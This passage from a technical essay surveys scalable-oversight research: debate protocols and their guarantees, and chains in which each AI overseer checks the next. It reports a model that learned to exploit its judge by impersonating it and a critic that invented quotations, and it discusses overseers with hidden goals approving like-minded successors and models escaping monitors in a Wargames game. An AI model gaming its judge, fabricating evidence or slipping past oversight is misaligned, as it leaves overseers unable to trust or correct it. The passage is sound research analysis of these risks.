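The errors can be correlated in any way, so $\rho$ is a worst-case version of the carry-over $a$. If $\rho$ is 4 and each subclaim is wrong at most 1% of the time, the claim above them is wrong at most 4% of the time.

Suppose the claim is that most published studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would require flaws in one sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. In the worst case, errors overturn a random quarter of the supporting studies at once. Each supporting study is then wrong with probability 1/4, and the verdict is wrong with probability 1, so $\rho = 4$.

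The margin of the majority makes a big difference. With many studies and a share $s$ in support, the same reasoning gives

$$\rho = \frac{s}{s - 1/2}$$

This is 2.25 if 90% of the studies support the drug and 51 if only 51% do.

For a true claim under an all-must-pass rule, $\rho$ equals $q$. The verdict is wrong if any of the $q$ subclaims is misjudged, which by the union bound has probability at most $q\varepsilon$. The probability equals $q\varepsilon$ when each subclaim is misjudged with probability $\varepsilon$ and no two are ever misjudged together. For a false claim with one false subclaim, $\rho$ is only 1, because the verdict can be wrong only if that subclaim passes. As before, adding parts to an all-must-pass tree increases false fails but not false passes.

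$\rho$ can't fall below 1 unless the subclaims have no effect on the verdict. If some combination of errors changes the verdict, those errors might always occur together, and the verdict would then be wrong as often as they occur. A low $\rho$ therefore limits how fast the error rate can grow but doesn't guarantee that it shrinks. Von Neumann's votes could reduce the error rate because he assumed that the components failed independently.

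### What the theorem guarantees

Let $V$ be the prover's total reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results.

Completeness means that an honest prover can earn a reliable reward. Suppose the prover can correctly answer every question in its tree for all but a share $\gamma$ of root questions (provability), and that the splits are $\rho$-stable for all but a share $\gamma$. Then on at least $1 - 2\gamma$ of the root questions, an honest prover earns

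$$\mathbb{E}[V] \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

on average, whatever the estimator does.

Soundness means that a dishonest prover can't do as well. For every prover strategy there is an estimator that limits its average reward over all root questions to

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{P[\text{prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

A prover that always answers wrongly therefore earns at most $\eta$, which the estimator can reduce by doing more computation. The estimator's strategy may use the prover's abilities, so that its estimates reflect what the prover can work out about the subclaims.

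Only completeness requires stability. If the prover knows a correct argument but every version of it is unstable, the estimator can defeat a true claim by slightly lowering many probabilities. Instability doesn't help a false claim pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that some true claims will fail because the protocol can't distinguish true from false claims when the arguments are unstable. Mathematical proofs are an obvious difficulty, since one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the protocol for the rest.

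Together, the two results give a guarantee about training. It applies when training settles close to an equilibrium in which the prover chooses its strategy first and the estimator responds as well as it can. If provability and stability each fail on at most $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions, the prover answers more than $1 - 5\varepsilon$ of them correctly. With $\rho = 4$, a depth of three and $\varepsilon = 2\%$, the permitted failure rate is

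$$\frac{0.02}{4^4} \approx 0.000078$$

A guarantee of 90% accuracy thus requires each condition to fail on fewer than about one in 12,800 questions. The limit is so strict because an honest prover is guaranteed only 1/256 of a point on an ordinary question but can lose a whole point or more when its argument fails. At a depth of five, the limit is about one in 205,000. Training might succeed with more failures, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

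Computation also limits the protocol. The estimator must represent all $2^q$ combinations of answers, so the computation it needs grows as $q\,2^{3q}/\eta^2$, ignoring smaller factors. Going from five subclaims to ten multiplies that computation by about 65,000. The accuracy guarantee also requires $\eta$ to shrink with depth, so each extra level at $\rho = 4$ multiplies the computation by at least 16.

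Limiting the estimator's work conflicts with the need for stability. Suppose a claim is decided by majority and two of its subclaims are false. With five subclaims, one mistake about a true one would overturn the verdict, and $\rho$ is 3. With nine, three such mistakes would be needed, and $\rho$ is about 2.3. More evidence can make an argument less sensitive to a single mistake, but each additional subclaim multiplies the estimator's work by roughly eight.

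The main theorem in the 2025 version was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim given the answers to others. The corrected version, dated July 2026, instead limits each subclaim's overall probability of error. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and are now co-authors of the paper.

### Objections from other researchers

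Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the first version of the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, on a forum for alignment researchers. Barnes praised the technical work there but said it did not solve her original examples. She said one could avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part was accepting honest arguments that look the same, and the protocol still rejects these if they are unstable. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem is.

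Barnes saw two ways around the problem of obfuscated arguments. They might be rare in practice, perhaps because debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument for what they know. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, a better protocol might identify cases where the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there was one.

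Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes two similar systems, and that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator can't defend against. This could matter in a hierarchy where a weaker, older model checks a newer one.

A third commenter asked about systematic human bias, such as always finding negative claims improbable. Irving described debate as a faster way of evaluating the full tree. If the bias makes the full evaluation unsafe, a debate that reproduces its result would also be unsafe, although some protocols might be robust to certain kinds of bias.

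### Random checks and a limit on debate

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The prover answers every subclaim, and the critic uses the same $\rho$ to calculate how sensitive the verdict is to errors in those answers. For example, a claim supported by 50 of 99 papers has a $\rho$ of 50, since one bad paper would overturn it. If $\rho$ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities based on how errors in each one could affect the verdict.

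If the prover's claim is false, enough of its answers must also be false to change the verdict. The critic therefore picks a false answer with probability at least $1/\rho$, even without knowing where the flaw is. After $d$ levels, it has caught the prover with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$.

With $\rho = 4$ and a depth of three, the chance that one debate catches a false claim is 1 in 64, so 191 debates are enough to catch it 95% of the time. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, a full check would take almost a million leaf judgments. With an all-must-pass rule and five subclaims per claim, the chance is only 1 in 125. Reaching 95% then takes 373 debates, so it would be easier to check all 125 leaves.

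The new protocol also has stronger guarantees, because it works on each question instead of on average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does. But Li and colleagues, like Brown-Cohen and colleagues, treat human judgment as correct by definition. If the judge were wrong at random 2% of the time, an honest prover would lose at least one of 191 debates 98% of the time. Comparing how often provers lose instead might show only a small difference, since an honest prover would lose 2% of debates and a dishonest one that the critic catches 1 time in 64 would lose about 3.5%.

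Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgments only by asking for them. When every split has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and all the leaves are different, a method that is right 95% of the time needs at least $0.9\,\rho^d$ human judgments, or 58 in the example with $\rho = 4$. They leave open whether a protocol could do better by making more use of the critic's ability to solve the problems.

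### Experiments with trained models

Irving and colleagues tested a very simple version of debate in 2018. Two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that could see only six pixels. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the task had no subclaims where an agent could hide a flaw.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as provers and estimators. The task was to answer questions about long passages, and more capable models judged the leaves. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover hardly changed during training. The larger models didn't improve reliably either. In one transcript, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimates stayed close to 50%.

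Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, because good incentives in theory don't ensure that a model can learn the right strategy. But they also list model size as a likely cause, and they kept the trees shallow. They trained the estimator directly on labels for the subclaims instead of on the protocol's rewards, and they did not test hidden flaws. The experiment shows that small models struggle to split claims and estimate probabilities, but it provides little evidence about whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

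A simpler form of debate has worked better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind to solve math problems and to criticize its own solutions in a separate role. A weaker Gemini model judged whether the final answer was right. The debate did not use subclaims, so it was closer to the one-sided critique discussed earlier.

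Without the critic, the model learned to exploit the judge. About 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without the critic.

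The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle mistakes. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy, even though the replies were often aggressive.

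*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer without an opponent. Debate helped only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. Splitting a claim might lower the level required, because the judge would have less to evaluate.

Kenton and colleagues also tested how easily a critic learns to persuade the judge of the truth. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when they trained it on correct labels, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdict was too hard to change or its feedback too noisy. A critic can therefore recognize a wrong answer and still fail to get the judge to reject it.

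## Chains in which each overseer trains the next

As AI systems improve, the judge in a debate may have to be an AI system too. Developers would need a reason to trust that judge, and might get one by having an earlier, weaker judge check it. In a chain of such checks, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, and if the oversight works, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call this nested scalable oversight, and in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* they estimated how often it would succeed. They count recursive reward modeling among the methods that might rely on it.

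Most earlier arguments for such chains were qualitative. Engels and colleagues wanted a failure rate that people could compare with safety standards in other fields, such as the US goal of less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation.

### Ratings for the overseer and the overseen

Their calculation uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If the overseer has a rating of $E_G$ and the model it oversees has a rating of $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

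$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between its rating and its opponent's. It wins half its games against an equally rated opponent, 24% when it is 200 points behind and 9.1% when it is 400 points behind.

A model that is good at catching deception may not be equally good at deceiving, so Engels and colleagues gave each model a separate rating for each role in every game. They had models play each other in both roles and fitted the ratings to the shares of games won. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

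Skill at a game was expected to depend on general ability in three phases. The weakest models can't really play, so small differences in their general ability don't affect their game rating. Above some threshold, the rating rises in a straight line with general ability, then levels off once a model plays as well as the game allows. All three phases appeared in a simple test game where players take turns advancing a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The calculations for chains use the sloping part, where a slope of 1 means that a model's game rating rises one point for every point of general ability.

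### Many short steps or a few long ones

A chain runs from a first overseer to a target, the strongest model that somebody has to oversee. Let $\Delta_g$ be the difference in general ability between them. Let $\Delta_d$ be the domain gap, which is the target's rating as the overseen player minus the first overseer's rating as an overseer. The chain covers $\Delta_g$ in $n$ equal steps. Every link must hold, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the links' chances. If both slopes are 1, all the links are equally difficult and the product is

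$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(\Delta_d - \Delta_g + \Delta_g/n)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

The table gives the results for a general gap of 500 points and two different domain gaps.

| Steps | Each link, $\Delta_d = 300$ | Whole chain, $\Delta_d = 300$ | Each link, $\Delta_d = -300$ | Whole chain, $\Delta_d = -300$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1% | 15.1% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 18.4% | 96.0% | 92.1% |
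| 3 | 54.8% | 16.4% | 97.5% | 92.6% |
| 4 | 60.6% | 13.5% | 98.0% | 92.2% |

Splitting a chain into shorter steps makes each step more reliable but adds steps that can fail. Two steps are best at a domain gap of 300, and three are best at −300, where the first overseer is already rated above the target.

Extra steps can help because the overseer has an advantage when the two players are equally able. In the first case this advantage is $\Delta_g - \Delta_d$, or 200 points. The steps add up to 500 points of general ability however many there are, but the overseer gets its 200-point advantage at every link. With one step it is 300 points behind. With two it is 50 points behind at each link, and with four it is 75 points ahead. Dividing the chain further can't raise a link's success rate above 76%, the rate for a 200-point lead, so the product of the links' success rates eventually falls towards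 zero.

If the overseen model has the advantage at equal ability, each additional step repeats the overseer's disadvantage. Extra steps also lower the chance of success when neither side has an advantage. At a general gap and a domain gap of 500 points each, the chain then succeeds 5.3% of the time with one step, 3.7% with two and 2.1% with three. Engels and colleagues proved that one step is best in this evenly matched case, and their simulations gave the same result when the overseen model had the advantage. At a general gap of 500 points, two steps beat one only if the overseer would be more than about 112 points ahead at equal ability.

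Steps can also be too short. As the overseer's advantage grows very large, the best number of steps approaches $\Delta_g \ln(10)/400$, or one step for every 174 points. With smaller advantages, the best steps are longer. For a gap of 500 points, the formula gives 2.9 steps, which agrees with the three in the table.

If the general gap grows from 500 to 1,000 while the domain gap stays at 300, the best chain has six steps and succeeds 76% of the time instead of 18%. The target is just as hard to oversee as before, but the overseer's advantage at equal ability grows from 200 points to 700, and the chain can use that advantage at every link.

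If the slopes differ, the links are no longer equally difficult. When the overseen player gains more from general ability than the overseer does, later links are weaker. For example, if the overseer is 200 points ahead at the first link, level at the second and 200 points behind at the third, the links hold 76%, 50% and 24% of the time, and the whole chain holds 9.1% of the time. Shorter steps near the top could therefore work better than equal steps, if developers have models at the right intermediate levels.

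### Estimates for four games

Engels and colleagues measured the slopes in four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify and vote out the one player secretly working against them. In Debate, a judge reads three rounds of argument between two models defending opposite answers and picks an answer. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects a program and decides whether another model has hidden malicious code in it. In Wargames, a monitor tries to keep a fictional company's AI from escaping in a text simulation, while a third model narrates events and decides the outcome.

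The last column of the table gives the estimated success rate for a target 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Overseer's rating as ability rises | Overseen model's rating as ability rises | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | rises | stays flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | rises faster | rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | rises slowly | rises steeply | 10.0% |
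| Wargames | rises | stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

The estimate for Debate is far higher than those for the other games, but it is less than two points better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games. The estimate is also little help in judging the benefit of a chain. If debaters don't get better with general ability, the first judge's task is equally hard whether the step is long or short, and each later link can only lower the product, so one step is always best.

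The flat line for debaters is still encouraging, because it means a better judge improves oversight and a better debater doesn't undo the gain. The judge's rating also rose with ability on two of the three other sets of questions Engels and colleagues tried. On the third, both ratings were mostly flat. Each set had only 20 questions.

In Backdoor Code, the overseer starts with an advantage that shrinks as both models improve. Two steps are best for moderately strong targets, but one step is best for very strong ones. The line for the overseen models is steep partly because stronger models are better at basic programming and more often produced a backdoor that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no more likely to get past the overseer than those from weaker models. The line could therefore level off once nearly all attempts work, which would make the estimate for strong targets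 too pessimistic. However, the backdoors were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people, so success against them may exaggerate how well the overseers would do in practice.

A forum post by the same researchers, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reports that success falls quickly to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, but the paper makes an exception for Debate, where success levels off near 50%. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), which studies deception in negotiations between models, cites the estimates as success rates below 52% at a gap of 400. This is correct but omits that three of the four rates are below 14%.

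### From single games to a chain

Engels and colleagues measured only single games and calculated the results for whole chains from them. The models' Chatbot Arena ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so every estimate for a gap of 400 points extends the fitted lines beyond the data. The calculation also assumes that neither player's rating levels off. All the models tested are now well behind the best ones.

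Small errors in the slopes can greatly change a chain's chance of success. In the example with a domain gap of 300, suppose the overseen player's slope is 1.2 instead of 1, but its rating is the same at the first overseer's level of ability. The best chain then succeeds 10.7% of the time instead of 18.4%.

It is also unclear whether winning one of these games shows that an overseer could train a trustworthy model, as recursive reward modeling requires. The overseen models deceived because they were prompted to, and the overseers didn't train them. Villagers who vote out the Mafia player have caught it once, but they haven't made it a reliable villager for the next game. Recognizing misbehavior is a different task from training a model to be trustworthy. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simplified and recommend applying the framework to actual training methods.

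Researchers have trained chains of models, though without an adversary. *Trust Functions* describes a chain for chess puzzles in which each student became the next teacher, starting with a model of 0.6 billion parameters and ending with one of 14 billion. At every link, a filter discarded labels that seemed unreliable. The final model solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% for a model of the same size trained directly by the smallest teacher with the same kind of filter. Without filtering, the chain reached 39.1% and direct training 38.1%. The filter had learned to recognize errors by training on puzzles with known answers, an outside standard that a hierarchy judging novels or safety research might lack.

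*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found no such benefit. Only the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, learned by reinforcement learning, and larger models then learned from smaller ones. Every chain did worse than direct training from the smallest model. Students with 14 billion parameters scored 76.8% when trained through a chain and 77.7% when trained directly, and longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones. Burns and colleagues, by contrast, had earlier found that intermediate models helped on chess puzzles. The differences between chains and direct training are small, but they show that dividing a large step into smaller ones doesn't automatically preserve more of what the first model learned.

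### Recovery between links

Multiplying the links' chances of holding assumes that no later link can repair a failure. In the earlier model, if each link fails with probability $b$, this assumption makes the carry-over $1-b$, and the error rate approaches 100% as the chain grows. If ten links each hold 90% of the time, all ten hold only about 35% of the time.

Now let a later link restore a failed chain with probability $s$. The error rate after link $k$ becomes

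$$e(k) = (1-s)\,e(k-1) + b\,\big(1-e(k-1)\big)$$

and settles at $b/(b+s)$. With $b$ at 10% and $s$ at 30%, the chain is in good order 75% of the time after ten links, and adding more links hardly changes this. Even if $s$ is only 5%, the figure after ten links is 46% instead of 35%. The chain of overseers who sometimes reverse a verdict, which von Neumann analyzed, is the special case where $s$ equals $b$.

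The chance of recovery depends on the type of failure. If an overseer is careless about one kind of mistake, a stronger successor might notice those mistakes. An overseer with a hidden goal might deliberately approve a successor that shares the goal, and $s$ could then be close to zero. Bowkis and colleagues give another reason for pessimism. In most fields, later experiments or real-world failures expose mistakes that reviewers missed. They argue that alignment has no safe way to expose such mistakes, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anybody discovers the error.

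A check on each overseer could repair some failures before the next model learns from them. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) analyzes similar checks for business agents that carry out a series of dependent steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a ten-step task succeeds 60% of the time without checks. A check after each step that repairs 56% of failures and spoils 1% of successes raises this to 73%. If the check spoils 5% of successes, the figure drops to 49%, so false alarms matter here as they did for critics. In a chain of overseers, a false alarm that only delays the next model would do less harm than one that leads developers to retrain a sound model badly.

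Engels and colleagues point out that if developers regularly run new chains and any failure means a permanent loss of control, the chance of remaining in control falls exponentially. If each chain has a 92.6% chance of success, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one failure in nine runs is about even.

### Blind spots that several overseers share

The product also assumes that the links are independent. Engels and colleagues note that dependence between steps could make errors worse or better, and a shared blind spot can have both effects.

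If the overseers at different links tend to fail in the same chains, the product of the links' success rates is too low an estimate of the chain's success rate. For the ten links that each fail 10% of the time, the product is 35%. But if all these failures come from one flaw that fools every overseer and is present in one chain out of ten, the whole chain succeeds 90% of the time. The same effect reduced false fails in an all-must-pass tree when the leaves made identical mistakes.

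As in the earlier trees, a shared blind spot does harm when one overseer is supposed to catch what another missed. Suppose each of the ten links has three overseers, any of which can stop a bad successor. Each overseer misses 10% of bad successors, independently from link to link. The chain then holds 99% of the time if the three overseers at each link also err independently of each other, but only 35% if they always miss the same successors. Shared blind spots also hinder recovery, because an overseer can't repair a failure it can't see.

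Bowkis and colleagues expect a lot of dependence, because successive agents may share weights, training data and human reviewers. They also warn that this dependence can change suddenly. For example, many safety results may rely on the assumption that models can't interfere with their own training. If a new model learns to do so, all of those results fail at once. Even an unbroken record of success at earlier links would then be poor evidence about the next one.

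### Oversight that adjusts after a failure

Some forms of oversight can tolerate occasional failures. In a method described by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, weaker overseers score the actions that a stronger agent proposes. An action loses points if the overseers rate it very differently from a cautious default, such as doing nothing. A number $\lambda$ sets how large this penalty is, and the system updates it after every action:

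$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is 1 if the action caused a violation and 0 if it didn't, $\alpha$ is the violation rate that the user will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. If $\alpha$ is 5%, 19 safe actions undo the extra caution from one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate stays at or below $\alpha$, even if an adversary chooses the situations. In a test on programming tasks, weaker overseers kept the violation rate close to the target for a stronger agent that was trying to misbehave.

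The guarantee holds only if the system detects each violation and a sufficiently cautious setting is safe. It also covers only the average, so it would help little if a single violation could be catastrophic. In a chain of overseers, the method could therefore limit frequent, visible mistakes at one link, but it couldn't correct for an overseer that approved a dangerous successor without anybody noticing.
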